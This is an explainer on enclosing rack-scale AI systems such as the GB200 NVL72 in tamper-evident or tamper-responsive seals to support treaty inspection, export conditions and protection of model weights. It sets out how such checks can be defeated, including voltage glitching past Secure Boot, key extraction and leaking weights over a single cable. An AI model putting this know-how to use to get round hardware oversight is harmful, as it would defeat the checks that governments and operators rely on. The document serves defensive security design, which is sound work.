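# Sealing a Whole AI Rack: GB200 NVL72 and Similar Systems as Tamper Boundaries

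## What it means to seal an AI rack

A rack-scale AI system is a cabinet of processors wired so closely together that they run as one computer. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 accelerators, chips built for AI computation, in one such cabinet. Sealing the cabinet means enclosing it so that tampering with the hardware either triggers a response or leaves evidence an inspector can find. This could help people who work on AI governance check, and sometimes limit, what owners do with large computers, and help people who work on AI security protect trained models from theft.

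### Why chips need physical protection

Much of the work on AI governance relies on the chips themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes accelerators that could report how much computation a training run used, show roughly where they are, or stop working without a current licence. But the party bound by the rule usually has the chip, and can modify it with enough time and tools.

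*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a common way to bypass Secure Boot, which lets an accelerator accept firmware, its lowest-level code, only if the manufacturer has signed it. The attacker swaps the firmware, then disturbs the supply voltage at the exact moment the chip checks the signature. If the chip has no defence against such glitches, the check passes and the chip runs the attacker's code, so its reports can no longer be trusted.

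Current commercial security features leave this gap open. Confidential computing, the most advanced of them, encrypts data while the chip works on it and supports attestation, a signed statement of the chip's identity and firmware that outsiders can check. Its designers assumed an attacker who controls the software around the chip. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI laboratories that expect attacks from the most capable states, notes that the commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

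*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to close the gap, called flexHEG. It is the first of three linked reports for ARIA, a British research funding agency, and the technical options report is the second. The first of the design's two parts is a guarantee processor, ideally a small open-source chip, which sits between the accelerator and the rest of the world and can read the data and instructions that pass. It can check them against agreed rules and sign a claim such as "training this model took fewer than a given number of operations", without revealing the model or the exact figure. In a stricter configuration, it also blocks whatever the rules forbid. It might require a firmware update every three months and stop the accelerator if none arrives, so that the rules can change as AI does.

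The other part is a secure enclosure around both chips. Without it, an owner could cut the guarantee processor out of the circuit. If someone breaks in, the enclosure wipes the secrets inside, including the key that signs the claims, and it can also permanently disable the accelerator by blowing many microscopic fuses.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that building all this into the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop mattering for frontier work, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. This delay is a large part of why an enclosure that goes around hardware people already own is appealing.

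### Boundary, evidence and response

The tamper boundary is the closed surface inside which people trust the hardware to be unmodified, and at which a seal must stop or reveal interference. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a similar term, *cryptographic boundary*, as an "explicitly defined continuous perimeter" around all the hardware, software and firmware of a device. A single chip's boundary is a package the size of a palm, while a rack's includes the doors, the floor panel and every hole for a pipe or cable. Because the boundary must be continuous, a gap in any of these breaks it.

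A boundary is tamper-evident if interference leaves a trace that a later inspection can find. The numbered seal on an electricity meter is an example. Anybody with pliers can cut it, but they cannot put the same number back, and the meter reader checks the number against the one on file. Such a seal works only if somebody inspects it and if it is hard to copy or to open without a trace. Petrie and Aarne point out that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated this way, though they doubt that anyone could defeat seals across a large fraction of a data centre without detection.

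A tamper-responsive boundary detects interference as it happens and reacts. The standard example is the hardware security module, a hardened device that a bank might use to store its cryptographic keys. Sensors watch the casing, and if somebody drills into it, the module erases the keys before the drill reaches them. The US government certifies such devices under a standard, currently NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the highest rating, level 4, from IBM and a firm called Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken them, but the makers publish little about how the protection works, and Petrie and Aarne do not claim that it would withstand an attack by a state. These modules also give off far less heat than an accelerator, which produces up to 1,200 watts.

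In some designs that fall between the two, the device can derive its secret key from physical properties of the enclosure wall, such as the electrical behaviour of an embedded mesh. Damage to the wall then destroys the key without any sensor or battery, and the device can no longer sign its statements. Petrie and Aarne warn that generating such a key may take seconds, which is too slow against some attacks unless active sensors back it up.

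### Who attacks, and for how long

One enclosure can address very different security concerns. In a hiring notice for TamperSec, a company that develops enclosures for AI hardware, Jonathan H lists both the theft of model weights and the disabling of on-chip governance mechanisms. But an enclosure good enough for one purpose can be useless for another. Most uses fall into three categories.

**Treaty inspection.** States might agree to limit AI development and let inspectors into each other's data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe the fullest version of this: every accelerator sits in a monitored facility, with inspectors on site, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared workloads. If doubts remain, the hardware is shut down and stays off. The adversary is the host, which owns the building, employs the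 technicians and has the hardware for its whole working life. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it could assign hundreds of specialists to defeating the enclosure. It may also have helped design that enclosure.

A party that wants to cheat on an agreement must do so in secret, since open refusal would alert the other parties. A seal that shows tampering after the fact is therefore enough, provided that inspectors find the evidence before the cheating succeeds. Inspectors also don't need to open everything. For the monitoring devices in such a scheme, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes tamper-evident enclosures and routine inspection of a random sample. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates checking for modified chips as easy if the chips are properly tamper-evident, so the difficulty lies in making a reliable seal.

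In **supplier control**, a government or manufacturer sells accelerators abroad on conditions, such as that they stay in one country or run only under a licence that expires. The adversary is the buyer, or whoever has the hardware after the buyer. This owner can keep the hardware indefinitely, take it to a laboratory, ruin a few units for practice and work openly. Petrie and Aarne imagine a state that publicly breaks its commitments and assigns thousands of experts to the attack. Evidence of a broken seal won't deter such an owner, because no inspector will ever see it. The enclosure therefore has to disable the accelerator before the attacker can disable the mechanism that enforces the conditions.

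This is the hardest of the three to satisfy and the least attractive to a buyer, who may worry that a distant supplier could trigger it in a dispute. Petrie and colleagues recommend making the detection and response circuits self-contained and separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger them remotely. The buyer also bears the cost of false alarms, and a single one in a rack-sized enclosure could destroy 72 accelerators.

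**Weight protection.** A model's weights are the numbers it has learned, and anyone who copies them has the model. In this use, the owner is honest and wants the seal. The attackers are outsiders or a rogue employee, and they may have large resources. Thiergart and colleagues plan for operations on the scale of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. But the owner's guards leave attackers little time at the hardware, perhaps minutes. The draft standard borrows the US rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, which require guards to respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the material is stored. A technician on staff gets more time, spread over many short periods.

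A thief may need to compromise only one device to steal a model's weights, and finding evidence of tampering later does not recover them. The enclosure must therefore erase keys and data as soon as it detects tampering. It need not destroy the chip, though Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator should send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that staff investigate any that stops sending it before it goes back to work. Thiergart and colleagues already ask for shielded rack enclosures around the systems that process protected models, but these are meant to contain radio emissions and may still open with an ordinary key.

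How strong any of these seals must be depends on the attacker's means. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts attackers into three tiers:

- Commercial actors want to escape licence costs or reporting duties. They mostly attack firmware and software, and known techniques such as signed firmware can in principle stop them.
- Well-resourced non-state actors, working where the local authorities leave them alone, can add selective physical attacks. Voltage glitches belong here, as does reading secrets from a chip's power draw, and commercially available tools suffice for both.
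- Nation-states have failure-analysis laboratories that can strip a chip's packaging, probe its wires and edit its circuits with an ion beam.

Ansari argues that the third tier is less alarming than it sounds, because editing thousands of chips one at a time would cost too much. The standard should therefore be the one the International Atomic Energy Agency applies to nuclear material, that an attack leaves evidence, rather than absolute tamper-proofing. This reasoning suits treaty inspection well, but it does little for supplier control, where nobody inspects the hardware for evidence, or for weight protection, where a thief may need to attack only one chip. Ansari also thinks that a state's more serious option is to plant a flaw across a whole production run during design or manufacture. A seal doesn't help with that, because the flaw is already inside when the rack is sealed.

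There is reason to doubt even the treaty case. The third flexHEG report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), warns that although auditors can verify firmware or a chip's logical design after the fact, physical defences are much less open to formal proof, and existing ones may be insufficient for high-stakes international use.

### Why the rack

Petrie and Aarne leave the size of the enclosure open. It could hold one chip, one circuit board, several accelerators in a tray, many in a rack, or anything up to an entire data centre. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes something close to the data-centre version, with attestation for the whole building and tamper-evident cameras that third parties can watch.

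The NVL72 makes the rack an obvious candidate for sealing. It is a liquid-cooled cabinet with nine switch trays and 18 compute trays, which are removable shelves that each hold four Blackwell accelerators and two CPUs. Copper cables at the back, called the NVLink spine, connect every accelerator to the switches and, through them, to the other 71 accelerators. This very fast scale-up network stays inside the cabinet. Slower optical links, called the scale-out network, connect one rack to another.

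Sealing the whole rack keeps the copper NVLink cabling inside the boundary. With any smaller boundary, NVLink traffic crosses it, and the operator must encrypt that traffic or leave it exposed. Petrie and Aarne estimate that, on the older H100 accelerator, encrypting all NVLink traffic would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, against roughly 0.5% for traffic bound for the wider network. A sealed rack needs to encrypt only the traffic bound for the wider network. Sealing also fixes which accelerators share a fast network. Petrie and Aarne list a hidden bridge between two supposedly separate clusters as a possible attack, and nobody can fit one to the spine of a closed cabinet. The enclosure can follow the dimensions of a standard rack and leave Nvidia's boards unchanged, which should make it quicker to build than anything at chip level. Ansari argues that an enclosure of any size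 lets the designer concentrate the defenses on one hardened perimeter, whereas a scheme that scatters small security blocks across a chip has to defend each of them.

The industry has also been moving toward treating the rack as one unit, for its own reasons. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), analysts at SemiAnalysis, call the rack a unit of compute, "a single distributed accelerator". NVIDIA advertises the successor system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, as the first rack-scale trusted execution environment, meaning that the zone protecting code and data from outside software now spans the cabinet. This is partly marketing, and a rack that computes as one machine may still be awkward to seal as one. The successor also weakens the case for sealing the whole rack because, according to VentureBeat, it encrypts the entire NVLink fabric, and copper that carries only encrypted data has less need of physical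 protection.

The comparison uses an example site with 139 NVL72 racks, the fewest that hold 10,000 accelerators. They contain 10,008 accelerators in 2,502 compute trays. The site is large enough to matter, since Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, an earlier and slower chip. At 1,200 watts each, the accelerators alone could draw 12 megawatts. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites do not reliably find data centres below 10 megawatts, so this site is near the smallest that an inspectorate could expect to discover from orbit.

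Sealing each rack gives inspectors 139 objects to check, compared with 2,502 for trays or 10,008 for chips. Suppose they check 14 randomly chosen racks, a tenth of the site, on each visit, and the seals show every opening. If the owner has opened ten racks, one visit has about a two in three chance of catching at least one. If the owner has opened only one, a single visit has a one in ten chance of finding it, and twelve monthly visits, each with a new random sample, have about a 72% chance. These odds are acceptable for a treaty when useful cheating takes many racks. If someone steals the model weights, even checking all 139 racks would only reveal the theft after it happened.

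## Counting what crosses the rack's walls

To recognise an unwanted hole in a rack's enclosure, an inspector needs a list of the holes that belong there. Network cables, power feeds and coolant pipes all have to pass through the tamper boundary, and each place where one does is called a penetration. The number of penetrations depends on where the boundary runs, because different things cross a seal around the cabinet than a seal around each compute tray. Nvidia publishes enough detail to count most of the penetrations in either case.

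### What the cabinet contains

The rack is 600 mm wide, 2,236 mm tall and 1,068 mm deep, and an extension frame adds 132 mm of depth, according to *Case Study* (Norton, 2025), a conference talk by one of Nvidia's mechanical engineers. An enclosure the size of the rack and frame together has about 9.5 square metres of surface, including the floor and roof.

NVIDIA's *Hardware*, a page of the manual for its own-brand version of the rack, lists 18 compute trays and nine switch trays, which together take up more than half of the rack's height. Each switch tray holds two NVLink switch chips. The switch trays sit together in the middle, with ten compute trays above them and eight below, so no cable between an accelerator and a switch has to run the full height of the rack.

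The other equipment serves the trays:

- Two small Ethernet switches carry management traffic, which operators use to monitor, restart and reinstall the machines.
- Eight power shelves convert the building's alternating current to direct current at about 50 volts.
- A copper bus bar runs down the back and delivers that current to the trays.
- Manifolds, also at the back, distribute coolant to the trays and collect it again.
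- The NVLink spine is a set of cartridges packed with copper cable.

Each of the eight power shelves can supply 33 kW, for a total of 264 kW, and the rack draws about 120 kW. Four shelves can therefore run the rack if the other four lose their supply.

Network cables plug into the front of the trays. Power, coolant and NVLink connect at the back through blind-mate connectors, which join when a technician slides the tray in from the front. This suits a sealed cabinet because a tray can go in or out while the rear door stays shut.

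### Where the spine's 5,184 cables come from

Patel, Chu and Tseng (2024), in *GB200 Hardware Architecture*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, start from the speed of a single pair of wires. Each Blackwell accelerator can send 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, or 7,200 gigabits per second, and can receive as much at the same time. A differential pair, two wires that carry equal and opposite copies of one signal, moves 200 gigabits per second in one direction. An accelerator therefore needs 36 pairs for sending and 36 for receiving. Nvidia groups these 72 pairs into 18 links of four pairs each, so for the whole rack:

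72 accelerators × 18 links × 4 pairs = 5,184 pairs

Each cable in the spine contains one pair, so there are 5,184 cables. The count from the switch end is the same, since each switch tray has four connectors with 144 pairs each, or 576 pairs, and there are nine trays. At launch, Nvidia gave figures of 5,000 cables and two miles of total length, according to the trade outlet DCD, which is a little over 60 cm per cable.

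The switches have no spare ports, because the 18 switch chips have 72 NVLink ports each and the 72 accelerators have 18 links each, so both total 1,296. Extending the fast network to a second cabinet would require disconnecting accelerators from the spine or installing different switch trays, then running new cables out through the wall, and a closed cabinet makes both steps hard to hide.

Nvidia chose copper for its lower cost, power use and failure rate, not for security. Patel and colleagues calculate that optical links would have needed 648 transceivers, the modules that turn electrical signals into light and back, at about 30 watts and $850 apiece. These would have added 19 kW to each rack's power draw and about $550,000 to its cost, before Nvidia's margin. They would also have failed more often than copper. But copper at these speeds only works over short distances, so the fast network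 ends at the cabinet wall. If optics become cheap enough, or if buyers want more than 72 accelerators in one fast network, Nvidia would no longer have this reason to end the network there.

### The ports on a compute tray

A compute tray has eleven network ports on its front, and they serve three networks.

Four of them connect to the scale-out (or cluster) network, one for each accelerator, which makes 72 per rack. Each runs at 400 gigabits per second on its own ConnectX-7 adapter.

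Another four ports belong to two BlueField-3 cards, network adapters with their own processors, which handle storage and traffic to the rest of the data centre. Nvidia's two descriptions of these ports differ slightly. The manual lists two cards per tray, each with two ports at 400 gigabits per second. Norton's diagram shows one card in each half of the tray, with one port at 400 gigabits per second for general traffic and another at 200 for administration. The difference matters less than it appears to, because Nvidia rates the whole BlueField-3 at 400 gigabits per second, too little to run both ports at full speed in either version. Two cards therefore give a tray about 800 gigabits per second of this traffic.

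The number of BlueField ports also varies between buyers. Patel and colleagues expected most firms to leave out the BlueField cards and use other adapters. They pointed out that one ordinary adapter per tray is enough, because a fast link between the tray's two processors lets them share the adapter. Designers of a standard enclosure should therefore not assume 72 BlueField ports per rack. They would do better to fix and record the number of holes for each site, so that an inspector who finds an extra hole can question it.

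The last three ports are for management and run at one gigabit per second. One connects to the tray's baseboard management controller, a small computer that can restart the tray and report on it even when the main processors are off. The other two connect to similar controllers on the BlueField cards. Operators use this network to reinstall operating systems and to read temperatures, fan speeds and power draw. It is slow, but an attacker who controlled it could do more harm than one who tapped a cluster cable, because it gives access to the tray below the level of the operating system.

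The 54 management cables from the compute trays and those from the switch trays end at two Ethernet switches inside the rack. Only the uplinks, which connect these two switches to the rest of the site, have to leave the cabinet. This puts the Ethernet switches inside the boundary, so the seal has to protect them along with the accelerators.

### Penetrations of a sealed tray and a sealed rack

The table counts the openings for each boundary in a GB200 NVL72 that follows Nvidia's reference design.

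| What passes through | One sealed compute tray | One sealed rack |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster network (400 Gb/s) | 4 ports | 72 ports |
| BlueField network | 4 ports | 72 ports |
| Management (1 Gb/s) | 3 ports | Uplinks of two switches |
| NVLink | 288 wire pairs in 4 connectors | None |
| Power | Connection to the 50-volt bus bar | At least 8 feeds, if each shelf has its own |
| Coolant | 1 supply, 1 return | At least 1 supply, 1 return |
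| Cooling air | Openings at front and back | Openings at front and back |
| USB ports and drive bays | On the tray's front | None |

Sealing the whole rack instead of each tray requires fewer openings for the management network and at the back, where the 5,184 NVLink pairs stay inside the seal. It does not reduce the number of fast network cables crossing the seal, because all 144 leave the cabinet either way.

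The example site's 139 racks have 20,016 high-speed network ports on the boundary whether the trays or the racks are sealed. With sealed trays, 7,506 management cables, 5,004 coolant connections and 720,576 pairs of NVLink wires also cross a boundary. The site's 1,251 switch trays need seals too, since all NVLink traffic passes through them. With sealed racks, at least 278 coolant connections and 1,112 power feeds cross the boundary, but no NVLink wires do.

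Empty ports are also a bigger risk with a sealed tray than with a sealed rack. If a rack's enclosure has no hole for a cable, an unused socket inside is harmless while the door stays shut. On a sealed tray, the socket is on the outside, and anybody who can reach the rack can plug something into it. The same is true of the USB ports and storage bays. Each tray in Nvidia's version has four data drives of about 3.8 terabytes each, so a rack has 72, and a drive may hold a copy of the model. A tray seal has to cover the front of the bays, which a rack seal already encloses.

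Power feeds are harder to count than data ports because operators arrange them differently. In Nvidia's design, cables from a power panel elsewhere in the room supply power shelves inside the cabinet, which convert the power to 50 volts. Someone tampering with the supply from outside the rack has to work through the shelves and then the regulators on the boards. If only the trays are sealed, the bus bar is outside the boundary, and an attacker can tamper with it directly, bypassing the shelves.

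Chu and colleagues describe four larger shelves with two cables each for Vera Rubin, the successor system, which again makes eight feeds. But they also expect some large customers to put the power equipment in a separate cabinet. Meta has described one such arrangement, in which horizontal 50-volt bus bars connect the power cabinet to the accelerator rack. At the 220 kW that a Vera Rubin rack can draw, the bars would carry 4,400 amperes through the wall. A hole for a bar that size is much larger than one for a cable, and the enclosure has to insulate the bar as well as seal around it.

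One cable can be enough to leak a model's weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. One cluster port could send that out of the rack in 20 seconds, and even a management uplink limited to one gigabit per second would need only about two and a quarter hours. So if the traffic on any one cable is unprotected, the weights are about as exposed in a rack with 14 legitimate cables as in one with 144. Fewer openings do make the wall easier to inspect.

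### How much faster the network is inside

The claim that the rack is a natural unit rests partly on the network inside it being faster than the network outside. NVIDIA advertises 1.8 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth for each accelerator, which adds up both directions, while network adapters are usually rated for one direction only, and in bits rather than bytes. Dividing 1.8 terabytes per second by the adapter's 50 gigabytes (400 gigabits) per second therefore gives 36 to 1, when the true ratio is 18 to 1.

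A GB200 accelerator has 900 gigabytes per second of one-way bandwidth over NVLink and 50 over the cluster network, a ratio of 18 to 1. Including the BlueField cards adds 25 gigabytes per second out of the rack per accelerator and lowers the ratio to 12 to 1.

That ratio shrank within a year or so. The GB300 NVL72, the upgraded version of the rack, has the same NVLink speed but newer adapters. NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* lists 800 gigabits per second to the cluster network for each accelerator, which halves the ratio to 9 to 1. The GB300 rack also has one BlueField-3 card per tray instead of two. Vera Rubin doubles the speed of both networks, so the ratio stays at 9 to 1. AMD's competing rack, Helios, has an internal network as fast as Vera Rubin's, but each accelerator can use up to three 800-gigabit-per-second adapters for traffic to other racks, which lowers the ratio to 6 to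 1.

| System | Inside the rack, per accelerator, one way | To other racks, per accelerator, one way | Ratio | Cluster traffic leaving the rack, one way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 900 GB/s | 50 GB/s | 18 to 1 | 3.6 TB/s |
| GB300 NVL72 | 900 GB/s | 100 GB/s | 9 to 1 | 7.2 TB/s |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 1,800 GB/s | 200 GB/s | 9 to 1 | 14.4 TB/s |
| AMD Helios | 1,800 GB/s | up to 300 GB/s | 6 to 1 | up to 21.6 TB/s |

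The GB200's 18 to 1 ratio was something of an accident. Patel and colleagues put the usual ratio between the two kinds of network at between 8 to 1 and 10 to 1, and explain that the first GB200 racks shipped with previous-generation adapters because Nvidia's newer ones were not ready. The 18 to 1 figure is the most favourable case, so it doesn't describe rack-scale systems in general.

The last column of the table matters more to the designer of a seal. Cluster traffic through the wall quadruples from the GB200 to Vera Rubin, and whatever protects that traffic has to keep up. Vera Rubin may also need more cables. Chu and colleagues describe two ways to connect the eight cluster adapters in each compute tray, using either four or eight ports on the front of the tray. They think eight will be more popular, which would mean 144 cluster ports per rack instead of 72. A fixed cable panel built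 for a GB200 would then have too few holes for Vera Rubin.

The slower network also matters, because developers use it to train large models across hundreds or thousands of racks, splitting the work so that the heaviest communication stays inside a rack. A rack seal therefore does not stop an owner from joining sealed racks into a cluster as large as the cables allow. If an agreement limits the size of training runs, something must also monitor the 72 cluster ports. The seal can guarantee that there are only 72 and that no faster path exists.

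### Racks whose fast network does not end at the wall

Nvidia offered the GB200's 72 accelerators in one rack or two, and the two-rack version, NVL36x2, breaks the rule. It puts 36 accelerators in each of two neighbouring racks. Half of each switch chip's capacity connects to the spine, and the other half connects to the front of the tray, where copper cables run to the other rack. Traffic between accelerators passes through one switch within a rack and two between racks.

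Patel and colleagues count 162 of these cables per pair of racks, at 1.6 terabits per second each. Together, the cables carry 32.4 terabytes per second in each direction, which is as much as the 36 accelerators in one rack can send and 18 times that rack's cluster traffic. Sealing only one of the two racks would expose the busiest part of the system, and someone would have to encrypt all of that traffic or find another way to protect the cables. If the example site used this version, it would have 278 racks and 22,518 fast cables between them, more than the ordinary high-speed network ports in the single-rack version.

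The alternative is to put one enclosure around both racks. The two cabinets stand side by side, so the enclosure would need to be wider, and the site would still have 139 objects to inspect. But a designer who had seen only the NVL72 would make the enclosure too narrow. In July 2024, Patel and colleagues expected most buyers to choose the two-rack version, since few data centres could then supply and cool 120 kW in one cabinet. They also expected Meta to use a variant with one accelerator for each CPU, likewise spread over two racks. These forecasts were made before the racks shipped in quantity, so they are weak evidence of what data centres contain now, but an inspectorate cannot assume that an older site has the single-rack version.

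With Vera Rubin, Nvidia went back to a single form. Chu and colleagues report that it comes only as an NVL72, in one cabinet, with the same number of cables in the spine as before. Doubling the bandwidth would normally have required about 10,000 cables, and the 5,000 in the Blackwell racks had already caused reliability problems. Nvidia instead sends signals in both directions over the same pair of wires at once. The receiver at each end picks up its own outgoing signal on top of the incoming one, so it adds an inverted copy of the outgoing signal to cancel it. This suits a sealed rack because the bandwidth doubles and still no fast cable passes through the wall.

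The next generations offer a choice. Tom's Hardware dates Rubin Ultra, the next accelerator, to 2027, together with a new rack called Kyber that holds 144 accelerators, and Feynman, the generation after that, to 2028. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, describe the versions they expect of each. For Rubin Ultra, these are:

- NVL72 and NVL144, each in a single rack with copper cables
- NVL288, two Kyber racks joined by copper
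- NVL576, eight racks of 72 accelerators, with copper inside each rack and optical links between them

Feynman would come in NVL72, NVL144 and NVL1152 versions, the last consisting of eight Kyber racks joined by optical links. The Decoder lists only three versions of Rubin Ultra and omits the NVL288, so that version is less certain. Patel, Xie and Nishball also expect Nvidia to make the NVL576 in small numbers, mainly for testing, and warn that plans for the NVL1152 are likely to change.

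There is precedent for such a system failing to sell. When Nvidia launched the GB200, it announced that NVLink could join up to 576 accelerators. Patel and colleagues estimated that the parts needed to build a domain of that size would cost Nvidia over $5.6 million, mostly for optical links and extra switches, and predicted that almost nobody would buy one. The optics on the new roadmap are built into the switch package instead of plugged into the front, which saves power. It is unclear whether they are cheap enough to make eight-rack systems common, but that will probably affect the future of rack seals more than any decision by the seals' designers.

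Nvidia's LPX rack already has links that cross its walls too, though on a smaller scale. It holds 256 processors of a different type, which the start-up Groq designed to answer users' requests quickly. Patel, Xie and Nishball describe copper links between processors in the same rack, plus 400 gigabits per second per processor for links between up to four racks. Each tray's front panel has eight ports for these links and two for the Ethernet network that leads to the racks of ordinary accelerators. When the two kinds of rack work on the same request, the accelerators compute one part of each layer of the model and send the result over Ethernet to the Groq processors, which compute the other part and send it back. A seal around either rack then encloses only part of the running model, and the traffic between them is as sensitive as anything inside.

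AMD's Helios has almost the same layout as the NVL72. It has 72 accelerators in 18 compute trays and 12 switch chips in six switch trays, and its fast network runs through four cable cartridges at the back. AMD describes the rack, not the server or the chip, as the basic unit of AI computing. The cabinet follows a different, wider standard, so an enclosure built for Nvidia's rack would not fit it. Volume production of Helios is due to begin in the second quarter of 2027, according to The Next Web.

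Other makers have run the fast network between racks for years. Google uses optical switches to connect racks of its TPU accelerators into pods of thousands of chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 accelerators across a row of racks with optical links. Amazon's Trainium2 UltraServer combines four servers with 16 chips each, so a rack seal could enclose its fast network only if all four servers were in the same rack.

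| System | Accelerators in one fast network | Racks | Does a seal around one rack cut the fast network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 and GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 1 | No |
| GB200 NVL36x2 | 72 | 2 | Yes, 162 copper cables |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 1 | No |
| Rubin Ultra and Feynman NVL144 | 144 | 1 | No |
| Rubin Ultra NVL288 (expected) | 288 | 2 | Yes, copper |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | 576 | 8 | Yes, optical |
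| Feynman NVL1152 | 1,152 | 8 | Yes, optical |
| Groq LPX | up to 1,024 | up to 4 | Yes, at lower speed |
| AMD Helios | 72 | 1 | No |
| Amazon Trainium2 UltraServer | 64 | depends on layout | Yes, unless one rack holds all four servers |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | several | Yes, optical |
| Google TPU pod | thousands | many | Yes, optical |

The rack is a natural boundary for systems that keep their fast network on copper inside a single cabinet. These include Nvidia's main current products and AMD's planned one, which make up a large part of the market that an inspectorate would care about. Google's and Huawei's systems are not among them. A treaty that assumed sealed racks would be awkward to apply to a country that builds its AI on Huawei's CloudMatrix, where the equivalent of a sealed NVL72 is a sealed row of cabinets or a locked room.

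A site that wants rack seals can still choose hardware that allows them. Patel, Xie and Nishball expect a single-rack NVL72 in every Nvidia generation up to Feynman, and a 144-accelerator version alongside it from Rubin Ultra on. An owner who chooses single-rack hardware gives up the larger fast networks, which help most with running very large models, but keeps all the fast cables inside one cabinet. This suggests that agreements between states should define the sealed object as everything that shares one fast network, however many cabinets that takes. A rule that said only "rack" would encourage owners to buy the two-rack version, leaving half of the system's traffic running between the two sealed racks.

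## Protecting the data links that leave the rack

As long as a seal keeps people away from the NVLink spine, the operator can leave the spine unencrypted and concentrate on the network cables that pass through the enclosure wall. Encrypting the traffic on those cables prevents anyone who taps them from reading it. Logging the traffic lets an inspector check later what went out, and limiting its speed stops anyone from sending out a whole model in seconds.

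Nvidia already offers a similar mode on servers with eight H100 accelerators. It treats the accelerators and their four switches as one protected unit and leaves the links between them unencrypted to gain speed. Those links run across a single circuit board, which is harder to tap than the bundled cables in an NVL72, so an NVL72 needs a physical seal to justify leaving its links unencrypted.

### What encryption costs at the wall

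Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost for AES-GCM, a common algorithm that hides data and also reveals any change to it. The encryption takes about 50 operations per byte and the check for changes adds half as much again, for a total of 75. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second, so:

share of the chip = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

The H100's NVLink traffic of 900 gigabytes per second gives 3.4%, which Petrie and Aarne round to 3%. Their printed formula for PCIe, the connection that leads to the network card, mistakenly uses 3,000 gigabytes per second, the speed of the accelerator's memory, which would give 11% instead of their 0.5%. With the 128 gigabytes per second they give for PCIe elsewhere, the formula yields 0.48%, so their conclusion holds.

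The same formula works for a whole rack. A GB200 accelerator can send 75 gigabytes per second out of the rack, counting its share of the BlueField cards, and can receive as much. Receiving takes as much work as sending, because the chip has to decrypt what arrives.

| Traffic | Both directions together | Computing power needed |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, one H100 | 900 GB/s | 3.4% of an H100 |
| PCIe, one H100 | 128 GB/s | 0.5% of an H100 |
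| All fast network traffic through a GB200 rack's wall | 10.8 TB/s | 41% of one H100 |
| All NVLink traffic inside a GB200 rack | 129.6 TB/s | 4.9 H100s |
| Cluster traffic through a Vera Rubin rack's wall | 28.8 TB/s | 1.1 H100s |

Encrypting at the wall therefore takes about a twelfth of the work of encrypting the spine. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates for general-purpose hardware. The accelerators would do none of the work at the wall, because modern network cards have dedicated encryption circuits. Petrie and Aarne cite a card that handles 800 gigabits per second. Encryption also adds little delay, since the card can do most of the calculation before the data arrives.

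Because the seal encloses the network cards, data can cross the tray unencrypted from the accelerator to the card, which encrypts it just before it leaves the rack. If the seal enclosed only the accelerator chip, the chip would have to encrypt the data itself.

The racks also need to agree on keys. In the scheme Petrie and Aarne describe, the operator first declares which devices will exchange data. At the example site, each rack's guarantee processor would look up the public keys of its permitted partners, either in a local table or by asking an outside governance body for approval. It would then generate a random key for its outgoing traffic and send each partner an encrypted copy. Asking for approval would also help a treaty, because the outside body would learn each cluster's size before the work starts.

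This scheme gives each sender one key for all its receivers, since AI workloads often send the same data to many places. But every rack then holds the keys of all the racks that send to it. If all 139 racks train one model together, an attacker who extracts the keys from one of them can read the others' traffic to it and impersonate them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign their traffic with a private key that they never share. This would reveal forgeries but not prevent eavesdropping.

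Switches between the racks usually only forward data, so they can handle encrypted traffic without a seal. Some switches also do part of the computation, such as adding up results from many accelerators, a feature Nvidia calls SHARP. These switches have to decrypt the data first, so the operator must either seal them too or give up the feature.

Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard is stricter for links between buildings. It specifies two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. It also specifies a hardened, alarmed conduit around the cable, even though the traffic is already encrypted.

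### Where a monitor can sit

Encryption is little help against a host who owns the rack, so a treaty inspector needs a monitor that the host can't alter or bypass, placed where it can read the data before encryption.

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place to protect these links. Everything an accelerator sends to another rack normally passes through it, and operators can replace it without changing the accelerator, as Amazon does in its own NVL72 racks. The card can also read the accelerator's memory directly, although Nvidia's confidential computing currently blocks such reads. However, a GB200 rack with two BlueField cards in each tray has 108 network cards in total, so the example site would have to replace or reprogram 15,012. Large cloud companies also have their own network hardware and protocols, which would be costly to change.

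An in-line device between the tray's port and the hole in the wall needs less cooperation from the makers. It can treat the accelerators and cards as a black box and inspect what comes out. But if the card has already encrypted the traffic, the device can inspect only ciphertext, so the device should do the encryption. It also has to match the port's speed, so a site that moves to faster cards would have to replace it.

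A single gateway for the whole rack would be easier to inspect than 144 separate devices. But on a GB200 NVL72, it would have to carry about 43 terabits per second in each direction, roughly the capacity of a large data-centre switch, and its failure would cut off all 72 accelerators.

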